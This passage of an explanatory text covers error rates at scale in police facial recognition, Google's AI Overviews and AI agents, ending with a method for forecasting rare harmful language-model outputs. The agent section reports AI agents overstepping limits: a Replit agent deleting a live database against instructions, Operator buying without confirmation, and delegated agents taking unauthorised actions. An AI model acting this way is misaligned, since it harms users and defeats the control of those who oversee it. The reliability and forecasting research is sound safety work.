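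The Met calculates its false-alert rate by dividing false alerts by the number of faces scanned. For a deployment in Croydon on 9 January 2026, it recorded a rate of 0.01%, although one of the nine alerts (11%) was wrong. The first figure describes the risk to a passer-by, while the second is more useful to an officer deciding whether to stop someone. The 2026 record also includes about 50 alerts that the Met counts as true but unconfirmed. If all of these were wrong, about 2.3% of the year's alerts would be false.

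The Metropolitan Police argues that the system catches people who might otherwise remain at large. Its *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests in the year to September 2025, more than a quarter of them for offences involving violence against women and girls. One man arrested at Notting Hill Carnival had avoided the courts for nearly ten years. None of the ten false alerts led to an arrest. Officers did not stop four of the people wrongly flagged and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each.

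In Croydon, the Met also tried cameras on lampposts from October 2025 to March 2026. IET's *One arrest every 35 minutes during six month facial recognition trial* reports the Met's claim that the technology cut crime there by 10.5% compared with the same months a year earlier. A before-and-after comparison in one town centre cannot separate the cameras' effect from other changes over that year.

Critics dispute what counts as success. Big Brother Watch (2025), a campaign group, objected that most of the people the system flagged were not wanted for arrest. The Met made 962 arrests from 2,077 alerts, which is consistent with this objection. The Met counts an alert as true if the person is on the watchlist, which includes people whom officers want to check rather than arrest, such as sex offenders under court-imposed conditions.

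The Met's error rates also depend on the threshold it chooses. Jacques (2025), in *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*, gives the Met's minimum similarity score as 0.6 and its usual setting as 0.64. The UK's National Physical Laboratory found the system accurate at these settings and balanced across ethnic groups and sexes. A higher threshold produces fewer false alerts but misses more wanted people. Deployment records include false alerts but cannot include wanted people who passed unnoticed, so a low false-alert rate alone does not show that the system finds most of the people on its list.

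A laboratory result for one algorithm and threshold is also weak evidence of how others will perform. Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* describes strong laboratory results for algorithms from NEC and Idemia, but disproportionate differences between groups for an old Cognitec algorithm.

Eight of the ten false alerts in the Met's annual report involved black people, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The Met replied that the sample was very small and that the imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether chance could explain the imbalance depends on what share of the people who walked past the cameras were black. If half were, the chance of at least eight of ten false alerts involving black people would be about 5%. If a quarter were, it would be about 1 in 2,400. The makeup of the watchlist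 could also matter, because the software flags people who resemble someone on it.

Even if the error rate per face were the same for everyone, people whom the cameras scan more often would get more false alerts. In 2026 the Met took its cameras to North End in Croydon 30 times and to Richmond, a wealthier area, twice. It says it chooses places by their crime rates. The London Assembly's *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (2026) presents the opposing view of Garbett, a Green Party member, that the technology disproportionately affects black and brown communities and lacks clear legal authority.

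The harm of a false alert also depends on how officers respond. In February 2024, cameras near London Bridge wrongly identified Shaun Thompson. South West Londoner reports that officers held him for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him, although he showed them several identity documents. Thompson and Big Brother Watch took the Metropolitan Police to court and lost. The Met's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* says the court found that the force's policy complied with human rights law.

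### How false candidates multiply with the gallery

London's false-alert rate is low partly because the watchlist is short. The software compares each face with about 18,000 others, so scanning 4.65 million faces took roughly 84 billion comparisons. These produced 17 confirmed false alerts, or about one per five billion comparisons. If the Met used the same threshold with a watchlist of 1.8 million people, it could expect about 1,700 false alerts from the same crowds.

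The earlier formulas for failures also apply when a detective searches a gallery for one face, with the size of the gallery as the exposure. The table covers searches for someone who is not in the gallery. It assumes that each comparison between different people has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others.

| People in the gallery | Expected false candidates per search | Chance of at least one |
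|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 12 million | 12 | 99.999% |

Real comparisons are not independent, because a blurry picture may resemble thousands of people while a sharp one resembles nobody. Still, a threshold that works well for a small gallery can give a detective far too many names when the gallery is large.

Many detectives search without a threshold. The software then returns the most similar faces, however low their scores, even if the culprit is not in the gallery. Suppose a police force runs 100 such searches, and the culprit is in the gallery in 60 of them. If the software ranks the culprit first in 45 of those 60, the top candidate in the other 55 searches is innocent.

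Enlarging the gallery makes it more likely to contain the culprit. But if the culprit is missing, the best match is the closest look-alike among millions instead of thousands, so the wrong candidate looks more convincing.

### NIST's tests and police photographs

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) measures the accuracy of gallery searches with two error rates. The false negative identification rate is the share of searches for people in the gallery that fail to return them. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people not in the gallery that return a candidate above the threshold. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate and increases the false negative rate. Without a threshold, the false positive rate is 100%.

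NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2018) used 26.6 million fairly well-controlled portraits of 12.3 million people. The best algorithms failed to rank the right person first in fewer than 0.2% of searches.

Algorithms have improved since then. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), which supplies face-recognition software, announced in August that it ranked first in most scenarios of NIST's latest test, including searches of a mugshot gallery of 12 million people. It also said that its errors on visa and border photographs had fallen by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. The company was reporting its own results, and a relative fall does not show how many errors remain.

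These tests use better pictures than much police work does. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) attributes its low error rates to mostly excellent mugshots of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present, and warns that other conditions differ. A shop camera may record a thief from above, in poor light, with a cap covering half the face.

The measured rate depends on the test pictures even within NIST's own work. NIST (2021) removed images that should not have been in its mugshot tests, such as profile views, tattoos of faces and faces on T-shirts. This lowered the false negative rates of all the algorithms without any change to the software.

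NIST compared demographic groups by setting each algorithm's threshold so that the false positive rate for white men was 0.3%, 3% or 30%, then applying the same threshold to other groups. The test reflects a real problem for police, who normally use one threshold for everyone.

NIST's wider 2019 study covered 189 algorithms. When the software compared two photographs, false matches were often 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. In gallery searches, false positive rates were higher for African American women, but some of the most accurate algorithms showed little difference between groups. The 2018 *Gender Shades* study, often cited on this subject, tested software that classifies faces by sex rather than matching them.

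The test of Cognitec's older algorithm shows that a police force cannot assume its software has error rates as low as those of the newest algorithms.

### The arrest of Robert Williams

In 2018, someone stole watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. Police had two blurry pictures from the shop's cameras, and a face-recognition search matched the thief with a driver's licence photograph of Robert Williams, who is black. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) represented him in court, and its *First Amended Complaint* (2023) gives his side of what followed.

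Police put Williams's photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor for the shop, who picked him. She had watched the recording but had not seen the theft, so she could only judge which photograph looked most like the man in the video, much as the software had already done.

In January 2020, officers arrested him at his home in front of his wife and young daughters. Metro Times reports that they held him for 30 hours in an overcrowded detention facility, where he slept on a cement floor. He sued in April 2021, and the city settled in June 2024. The payment was $300,000, according to *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (White, 2024).

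Detroit's police had already changed their rules. In a statement printed in FOX 2 Detroit's *Facial recognition false arrest of man by Detroit police wins settlement*, the department said only general policies applied at the time of the arrest. It later required three independent sign-offs before investigators could use a match, and told them to treat it only as a tip. The police chief announced further rules in August 2023, after a woman who was eight months pregnant said police had wrongly charged her with carjacking.

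The settlement went further and barred Detroit police from arresting anyone on a match alone, or on a photo line-up that follows directly from a match, according to IBTimes UK's *Facial Recognition Fail*. ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft* reports that the department also agreed to review its face-recognition cases from 2017 to 2023. Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) notes that Williams and the ACLU did not get everything they wanted.

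### Known wrongful arrests

By June 2026, the ACLU had identified at least 15 people in the United States whom police had arrested since 2019 because of false matches, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026). The count includes only cases that became public, and someone who never learns that software first suggested his name has no reason to report a false match.

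The count also omits the number of searches police ran, so it can't be converted into a rate per search. Police in Britain alone run more than 25,000 gallery searches a month on their national database, according to Eurasia Review. If one search in 100,000 led to a wrongful arrest, that volume would produce about three a year. Fifteen known cases in seven years could therefore reflect a low rate per search or many hidden cases.

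The harm in each case is easier to establish. In April 2025, a man in Jacksonville, Florida, bought a car that turned out to be stolen. The sheriff's office ran surveillance footage of the seller through face-recognition software, which flagged Jalil Richardson as an "85 percent match". He lived 400 miles away in North Carolina, and his time cards showed he was at work at the time of the sale. He spent 86 days in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges, and he says he lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children.

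An 85% match is a similarity score, not an 85% chance that the software has found the right person. Several people in a large gallery could score as high or higher. The chance that the candidate is guilty also depends on whether the culprit is in the gallery and on other evidence, such as where the candidate lives.

### Why the human check can fail

Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, agrees that a match is not enough for probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. Discussing the earlier wrongful arrest of Robert Dillon, he said he would probably throw out anyone who brought him a match as probable cause. His office also denies that face recognition decided Richardson's case. But Reason found that the only other investigative step anyone had identified was a photo line-up, which officers showed to the witness and his brother.

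In Dillon's lawsuit, the ACLU argues that such a line-up cannot properly check a match. A false candidate will, "by algorithmic design, resemble the actual perpetrator". Police then surround his photograph with pictures of people who resemble him, rather than people who resemble the culprit. The innocent candidate may therefore look more like the culprit than anyone else in the line-up, and an honest witness with a good memory may pick him for that reason.

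Suppose a suspect has a 50% chance of being guilty before a line-up, and the witness would pick him 60% of the time if he is guilty. If the police found him without regard to his looks, the witness would pick him only 5% of the time if he is innocent, so being picked raises the chance that he is guilty to 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.05), or 92%. If a face recognition search found him, he may be a close look-alike whom the witness would pick 50% of the time even if he is innocent. Being picked then raises the chance only to 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.50), or 55%. The line-up has added almost nothing in this case, although the police appear to have both a face match and a separate witness identification.

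An officer who compares the candidate's photograph with the original picture faces the same difficulty. The software selected the candidate for his resemblance, so noticing the resemblance adds little evidence that he is the person in the picture. A second officer's approval does not help much if both officers look at the same two photographs.

Live face recognition gives officers a better chance to correct a mistake because the person is in front of them. They can ask for identification and compare it with the name they already have. But Thompson's stop in London did not end quickly, even though he showed officers documents.

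Other cases suggest that some police skip even the weak checks. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) criticises police there for treating candidate matches as probable cause instead of leads to investigate. *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026) reports that a woman spent six months in jail after a false match. Her lawsuit alleges that police in North Dakota had no corroborating evidence.

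Eurasia Review proposes asking what reliable, independently obtained evidence would still connect the person with the crime without the software's suggestion. Phone records, fingerprints or stolen goods could provide that connection, because none of them depends on the suspect's appearance. Richardson's time cards were also independent evidence, and they pointed to his innocence.

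## Google's AI Overviews and errors at the scale of search

An AI Overview is a short written answer that Google shows above its ordinary search results. Google's search system finds relevant web pages, and a version of its Gemini language model writes a summary that links to some of them as sources. Google released the feature to everyone in the United States in May 2024. By July 2025 it had more than two billion monthly users worldwide, as Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery note in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026).

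The links in an AI Overview let readers check its answer, but few readers use them. Chandler (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, cites a Pew Research Center finding that people who saw an overview clicked one of its links only 1% of the time. Most people who get a wrong answer therefore have to rely on their own knowledge to notice the error.

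### The errors of May 2024

Soon after the launch, overviews included advice to put glue on pizza and to eat rocks. Google discussed these errors, and the many faked screenshots that circulated with them, in a blog post titled *AI Overviews*. It blamed the rocks answer on a "data void", a subject on which the web has little good material. Almost nobody had ever asked Google how many rocks to eat, and one of the few pages on the question was a satirical article that a geological software company had republished. The overview linked to that page. The glue advice came from a discussion forum.

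An answer can therefore be wrong even when the linked page fully supports it. Google responded by limiting its use of satire and forum posts and no longer showing overviews for some kinds of query. Fortune (2024) reported an estimate by BrightEdge, a marketing firm, that the share of searches with an overview had fallen from 84% to 15%. Google disputed this, saying that BrightEdge's queries were not representative of its traffic.

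Google reported finding content that broke its policies, such as harmful or obscene material, on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced an overview. But most wrong answers break no policy, and this rate counts a query once whether one person or a million people search for it. On accuracy, Google said only that overviews were on par with featured snippets, an older feature that picks out key information from a web page.

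### The Oumi test

In 2026, The New York Times published an independent test of Google's AI Overviews that it had commissioned from Oumi, an AI start-up. Oumi used SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions with known answers. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of the Times article, reports that the overviews were right 85% of the time in October 2025, when they ran on Gemini 2, and 91% in February 2026, after Google moved them to Gemini 3.

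Webb (2026) describes the method in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*. Oumi's software typed each question into Google, captured the overview and downloaded the passages it linked to. OpenAI's GPT-5 then compared the overview's answer with the known answer. A second model, which Oumi built, checked whether the passages supported each claim in the overview.

Oumi could not retrieve usable passages for every question, so its February results cover only 1,609 overviews:

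- 137 (9%) gave the wrong answer.
- 842 (52%) gave the right answer but made at least one claim that the linked passages did not support.
- 630 (39%) gave the right answer and had support for every claim.

The Times also reported that the share of correct answers without full support rose from 37% to 56% between the two rounds. Those percentages come from the 158 questions for which Oumi had usable overviews both times, and in Webb's breakdown they are shares of all 158 overviews. As shares of the correct answers, they would be about 42% and 60%. The rise is too large to attribute to chance, even with so few questions.

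An unsupported claim may well be true. Webb acknowledges that Gemini may have used text elsewhere on the linked pages, or sources that Google does not show. Xu and colleagues checked claims against the full text of the linked pages and found 11% unsupported, compared with 33% in Oumi's test. They also used popular queries instead of obscure ones, so checking the full text may explain only part of the gap.

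The 91% also leaves out some errors, because Oumi judged only the answer to the question asked. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* describes an overview that correctly stated the baseball player Dick Drago's age at death but got the date wrong. Two people who type the same query seconds apart may also get different answers, one right and one wrong.

### How OpenAI chose the questions

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI built SimpleQA. Human trainers wrote questions with a single indisputable answer that would not change over time, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. A second trainer answered each question independently, and OpenAI kept the question only if the two trainers' answers agreed.

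To make the benchmark hard, the trainers also collected four answers to each question from OpenAI's models and kept the question only if at least one was wrong. GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's best models, answered just 38% of the questions correctly.

Some of the official answers are wrong too. When a third trainer answered 1,000 of the questions, Wei and colleagues found real problems with 2.8% of the questions, such as ambiguous wording or reputable sources that disagreed. If about 3% of the official answers are unreliable, Oumi's 9% could correspond to a true error rate from 6% to 12%, depending on whether the faults caused right answers to be marked wrong or wrong answers to be marked right.

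Sampling error is smaller. For an error rate p measured on n questions, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.09, the formula gives 0.9 percentage points for the full 4,326 questions and 1.4 points for the 1,609 that Oumi assessed. It treats the questions as a random sample of the searches people make, which they are not.

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a critique of SimpleQA from Google, found that 119 of the benchmark's questions are about when towns in Colombia were founded. About a third of SimpleQA's answers are dates. Everyday searches are probably easier on average than these questions. If overviews were wrong on 9% of obscure questions and 1% of ordinary ones, and a tenth of searches were obscure, the overall error rate would be 1.8%.

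But the difficulty filter may matter less than it seems, because OpenAI's models had to answer from memory, while an overview can look up an award winner on the web. SimpleQA also excludes some searches that may be harder for an overview, such as requests for advice and questions about recent events. Its answers never change, so it can't detect errors like the one that opens the Times article. A man asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died, and the overview, directly above a news story about the death, said there were no credible reports of it.

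### Google's objections

Google spokesman Ned Adriance said the study "has serious holes" and does not reflect what people search for. In Ortiz's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026), Maarten Sap, a language researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, calls the point about real searches "somewhat valid", but argues that outside tests are essential because companies have a conflict of interest.

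Scores on Google's own benchmarks reveal little about the error rate in ordinary searches. SimpleQA Verified corrects many of the faulty answers and removes near-duplicates, but it also drops questions that all the leading models get right. According to *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), Google built another set from questions that reflect the interests of many users, then kept only those that models found difficult. Google could estimate the error rate in ordinary searches by checking its answers to a random sample of real queries. In Ortiz's article, David Bader of the New Jersey Institute of Technology points out that Google has not published comprehensive, independently verified accuracy data.

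Google also objected that Oumi had used one AI model to grade another. This is a weak objection to the 91% figure, because GPT-5 only had to compare a short answer with the official one. Wei and colleagues read 300 verdicts from an earlier grader of this type and disagreed with two.

The objection is stronger against the figures on unsupported claims. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) compared 100 verdicts from an openly available version of Oumi's claim checker with those of human readers. The checker and the readers disagreed on 19, and in 16 of these the checker had rejected a claim that the readers thought the source supported. Oumi used a newer version, but Webb mentions a hand check of only 25 accurate overviews.

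### From an error rate to wrong answers per hour

The Times article said that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. Google handles more than five trillion searches a year, or about 571 million an hour, and an error rate of 10% would give 57 million wrong answers an hour. This calculation assumes that every search produces an overview. Chandler assumes that half do and uses an error rate of 9%, which gives 225 billion wrong answers a year, or about 26 million an hour.

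In March and April 2026, Xu and colleagues measured how often overviews appear by running 55,393 searches taken from Google's lists of trending queries. Overviews appeared for 13.7% of all the searches, 64.7% of those phrased as questions and 9.5% of the rest. The table shows how much the hourly total depends on these choices.

| Share of searches with an overview | Error rate | Wrong answers per hour |
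|---|---|---|
| 100% (implied by the Times figure) | 10% | 57 million |
| 50% (Chandler's assumption) | 9% | 26 million |
| 13.7% (measured on trending queries) | 9% | 7 million |
| 13.7% | 1.8% (the hypothetical mix above) | 1.4 million |

None of these rows measures Google's actual traffic. Just over half of the trending queries were about sport, and people who look up a team's name may seldom see an overview. Still, at this scale, even the lowest estimate exceeds a million errors an hour.

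For a single user, the error rate matters more than the total number of errors. Someone who reads ten overviews a day would have a 61% chance of getting at least one wrong answer that day if 9% are wrong, and a 17% chance if 1.8% are. Errors at either rate are too common to count as rare failures, since anyone who checked a hundred overviews would probably find some.

### Would ordinary search results do better?

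The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* notes that Oumi did not test whether people would have found better answers in the ordinary search results. Web pages contain mistakes and readers misunderstand them, so overviews would reduce the number of errors if people who read the pages themselves got the answer wrong more than 9% of the time.

Researchers have compared the sources that overviews cite with those in ordinary results, but not the accuracy of what people learn from each. Xu and colleagues scored the credibility of websites from 0 to 1. The sites that overviews cited averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for those on the first page of ordinary results. Agnoli and colleagues found a small difference in the opposite direction for health questions. Overviews cited more commercial publishers, such as WebMD, while the top five ordinary results included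 more government sites and academic health systems.

Better sources might not make AI Overviews much more accurate. In Agnoli and colleagues' study, overviews whose claims had more support from the linked pages were no more accurate than the others, and overviews with no links were about as accurate as those with links. One possible explanation is that Gemini writes much of the answer from what it learned in training and adds the links afterwards, but the study could not test this.

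### Wrong answers about health

The hourly totals count every error equally. In one of the Times examples, an overview gave 1987 instead of 1986 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, a mistake that would harm few people. At 7 million wrong answers an hour, there would be about 60 cases of serious harm a year if one wrong answer in a billion caused it, and about 60,000 if one in a million did. Nobody has measured that fraction, so we can infer very little about the total harm from the total number of errors.

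Errors in health searches can be severe. In January 2026, The Guardian reported that overviews had given misleading information about liver tests. Experts called this information "dangerous" and "alarming" (Gregory, *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm*, 2026). The overviews listed normal ranges without explaining that these depend on age, sex and ethnicity, according to Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026). Seriously ill people could compare their test results with these ranges and wrongly conclude that they were healthy.

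Google then stopped showing overviews for some of these searches. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* (2026) confirmed that two of them, including "what is the normal range for liver blood tests", no longer produced an overview. IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* reports that slightly reworded versions could still produce one. Google said it does not comment on individual removals, but acts when overviews lack context or break its policies.

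Agnoli and colleagues tested health answers more systematically in September 2026. They put 3,611 questions from OpenAI's HealthBench benchmark to Google, and 96% produced an overview. Physicians had written marking criteria for each question, and GPT-4.1 used them to grade the answers. In earlier tests, GPT-4.1 had agreed with physicians slightly more closely than physicians agreed with one another.

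For 2,065 of the overviews, the criteria named a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid. Of these, 22.2% made at least one such claim. This rate covers only questions where physicians had anticipated a particular mistake, and HealthBench questions are longer than most searches, so it is not the error rate for all health searches. Of the 413 overviews for questions that called for an emergency referral, 94.9% advised seeking care with appropriate urgency, and about 21 (5.1%) did not.

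Omissions accounted for most of the accuracy points that overviews lost, and stated errors for only 11%. The liver answers had the same fault, since a range that is right for some patients can endanger others if the overview does not say whom it applies to. A test like SimpleQA, which compares one short answer with another, would not count such an omission as an error.

### False statements about people

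An error about a named person can harm that person every time someone searches for him. Ashley MacIsaac, a Canadian fiddler, learned of such an error in December 2025, when a First Nation cancelled his concert because an overview had described him as a convicted sex offender. The First Nation later apologised publicly. Search Engine Journal's *Google Sued For AI Overview Misinformation* reports that he is suing Google for at least $1.5 million. No court has yet ruled on his claims, and the false overview no longer appears.

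*Large Libel Models Strike Again?* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) describes a lawsuit in which a man in Utah makes similar allegations. He says an overview invented sex-crime accusations against him, that strangers confronted him in shops and petrol stations, and that he lost clients and now faces bankruptcy. According to his complaint, some people refused to believe his denials because the information had come from Google.

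Reporting such an error may not stop it from recurring. James Keene, an author who says he was once an FBI operative, alleges that overviews in May 2025 falsely described him as serving a life sentence. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Illinois let part of his case proceed in September 2026. In an amended complaint the following month, Keene alleges that false statements kept appearing until at least late September, long after he had told Google about them.

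A German court went further in June 2026 and held Google liable after two publishers in Munich sued because overviews had linked them to scams, according to Android Authority's *Court actually holds Google responsible for everything AI Overviews get wrong* (2026). The court treated the overviews as Google's own statements because no other website had made the accusation. It rejected Google's defence that users could check the links themselves, and Pew's 1% figure suggests that few would have done so. Google is contesting the ruling, according to So's *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (2026).

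## AI agents and failures too rare for tests to show

An AI agent uses software tools to take actions itself, often over many steps, whereas a wrong answer from a search engine does harm only if someone acts on it. An agent asked to rebook a flight might look up the booking, compare fares, cancel the old ticket and pay for a new one. A mistake at any step can spoil the whole task, and some mistakes, such as cancelling the wrong ticket, are hard to undo.

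An agent that never recovers from a mistake completes a task only if it gets every step right. If steps fail independently, the probability of this is given by the earlier formula, (1 − p)^n, where p is now the error rate per step and n is the number of steps. With a 1% error rate per step, such an agent completes only about 37% of 100-step tasks.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
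|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

To keep the same success rate on a task ten times as long, an agent has to make about a tenth as many errors per step.

Real agents sometimes recover from mistakes, for example by trying again when a payment page returns an error message. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right and fixes nine in ten of its mistakes completes 90% of 100-step tasks, as many as an agent that gets 99.9% of its steps right and fixes none.

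A second agent that checks the work could also catch mistakes, but it may miss the same ones as the first. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents running on the same model tended to fail together. They also cite some hierarchies in which agents took more unauthorised actions as they delegated work through more levels, even when they also completed more of their tasks.

### Task lengths at 50% and 80% success

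METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. It records how long skilled people need for each task, then fits a curve relating an agent's success rate to that time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate.

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's original set of tasks. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. The 50% horizon is the better-known measure, but the agent fails half the time on tasks of that length.

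Toby Ord, a philosopher who also writes on AI, proposed a simple model of how success falls with task length. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human working time. Success then decays like a radioactive substance. If T is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

0.5^(t/T)

This equals 0.8 when t = T × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32 × T. The 80% horizon should therefore be 32% of the 50% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.5, that would put the 80% horizon at about 93 minutes, but METR found 27 minutes, which is 9% of the 50% horizon. For 27-minute tasks, Ord's model predicts a 6% failure rate, while METR's curve gives 20%.

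One possible reason is that the agent can't do certain tasks at all, however short they are. Both of METR's figures would fit an agent that always failed 16% of tasks and, on the rest, had a constant chance of failure per minute and a 50% horizon of about 6.4 hours. Its errors would then cluster by kind of task, and splitting long jobs into short ones would not help with the 16% it always fails. Two points on a curve can't establish this, though, because other mixtures of easy and hard tasks would also fit them.

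Neither model is much use for estimating performance at the success rates a business would want before leaving an agent unsupervised. Extending METR's curve to 99% success gives a horizon of about 7 seconds, while Ord's model gives about 4 minutes. Both numbers are extrapolations, and they differ by a factor of more than 30.

### The same task, five times

A success rate also doesn't show whether an agent fails the same tasks each time or different ones. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

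The researchers used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require an agent to browse the web, work with files and reason over several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service, including refunds, cancellations and booking changes. They kept only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24.

Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, and made the agent's tools fail with a probability of 20%. They condensed the results into twelve measures:

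- Four measures of consistency compare repeated runs by their outcome, the kinds of action the agent took, the order of those actions and the resources it used.
- Three measures of robustness give the share of the agent's accuracy that survives tool faults, changed formats and reworded instructions.
- Three measures of predictability test the agent's stated confidence. They cover its calibration, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and its Brier score, which depends on both.
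- Two measures of safety cover how often the agent breaks a rule, such as checking a customer's identity, and how severe the breaches are.

The measure of consistent outcomes is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of the five runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if the agent succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three.

Two agents could both be right 60% of the time if agent A always completed the same 60% of tasks and agent B had a 60% chance on every task. A company could give agent A the tasks it can do and keep the rest for its staff. In five attempts at a task, agent B would succeed at least once 99% of the time, but all five times only 8% of the time. A demonstration that shows the best of several attempts would make agent B look far more dependable than it is.

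Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of releases, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The gains in reliability were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Outcomes remained inconsistent for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents usually chose similar kinds of action from run to run but varied the order.

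Most agents handled tool faults and changed formats well. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning caused more trouble, especially on GAIA. Newer models were better calibrated, but on GAIA their confidence predicted which tasks they would fail no better than older models' confidence did, and for some of the latest models it was a worse predictor.

Part of the gap between accuracy and reliability comes from how reliability is scored. Scores for handling tool faults and changed formats were already close to their maximum, so they had little room to rise. An agent that always fails a task also gets full marks for consistent outcomes. If it improves to completing the task three times in five, its consistency score drops from 1 to 0.04.

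Rabanser and colleagues answer a related objection, that a sufficiently capable model would be reliable anyway. They agree that a model with 100% accuracy would be perfectly consistent, but point out that current models are far from 100% on realistic tasks. Below that level, accuracy alone is not enough, as agents A and B show.

### Why safety stayed out of the average

The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues calculated safety separately:

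safety = 1 − (chance of a violation × average severity of a violation)

They excluded safety from the average because serious violations are rare but extreme harms, which good scores elsewhere could hide. Suppose an agent scores 0.70 on each of the other three parts and does catastrophic damage in 1% of its tasks. If that damage is rated at the maximum severity of 1, the agent's safety score is 0.99. Including safety in the average would raise the agent's overall score from 0.70 to 0.77.

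Even on its own, this safety score understates the harm of the worst violations. The researchers gave violations a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, so the worst counts only four times as much as the mildest. But permanently deleting a company's records may do thousands of times as much harm as putting a file in the wrong folder.

Recent models broke the rules much less often than older ones, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. The most common violations on τ-bench were wrong charges and refunds. The overall score leaves out the drop in violations, which is one of the clearest improvements.

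Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge several other limitations. Their two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and they used only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, for each. A language model judged the safety violations and may have made mistakes. The choice of measures and the way of combining them are partly subjective. Where they could, the researchers turned off the random sampling that varies a model's output, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than they were in these tests. The 2026 conference version corrects an error in an earlier preprint's calculation of consistent outcomes.

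They argue that measures like theirs could have given early warning of some well-known failures. A coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator agent bought something without the user's confirmation. Early warning is plausible if the fault appears often enough in testing. But five runs of a task without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%, by the exact calculation behind the rule of three. An agent that deletes a database once in 10,000 tasks would almost certainly pass such a test.

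### Forecasting behaviour that no test has produced

A developer may test a language model on a few thousand queries and then release it to users who send billions a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to forecast unwanted behaviour at that larger scale, even if it never appeared in the test.

A language model normally picks its words partly at random, so the same query can get a refusal 999 times and a harmful answer once. A test that records one answer per query would probably count this query as safe. Jones and colleagues instead estimate each query's elicitation probability p, the chance that one answer to it shows the behaviour. The forecast then takes four steps.

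First, they convert each probability into a score:

score = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p and spreads out very small probabilities that would otherwise all be close to zero. With natural logarithms, a probability of one in a million has a score of −2.6, one in a thousand has −1.9 and one in two has 0.4.

They then rank the queries by score and keep only the ten highest, because most queries are harmless and carry little information about the most dangerous ones.

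For each of the ten scores, they take the share of test queries that reach it. With 1,000 queries, one in 1,000 reaches the highest score and one in 100 reaches the tenth highest. They fit a straight line to the logarithm of this share:

log(share of queries above the score) = a × score + b

For many kinds of data, the logarithm of the share of values above a high threshold falls in a nearly straight line as the threshold rises. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records, gives a reason to expect this pattern. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores follow it.

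Finally, they extend the line. Among n queries, the highest score should be roughly the one that a share of 1/n exceeds. Setting the share to 1/n and solving for the score gives

highest score among n queries ≈ −(log n + b) / a

Here a is negative, so the score rises with n. Reversing the first step turns the score back into a probability. The table shows an invented example in which the score rises by 0.5 for every tenfold increase in queries.

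| Number of queries | Score that one query in this many reaches | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% | test |
| 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% | test |
| 10,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% | forecast |
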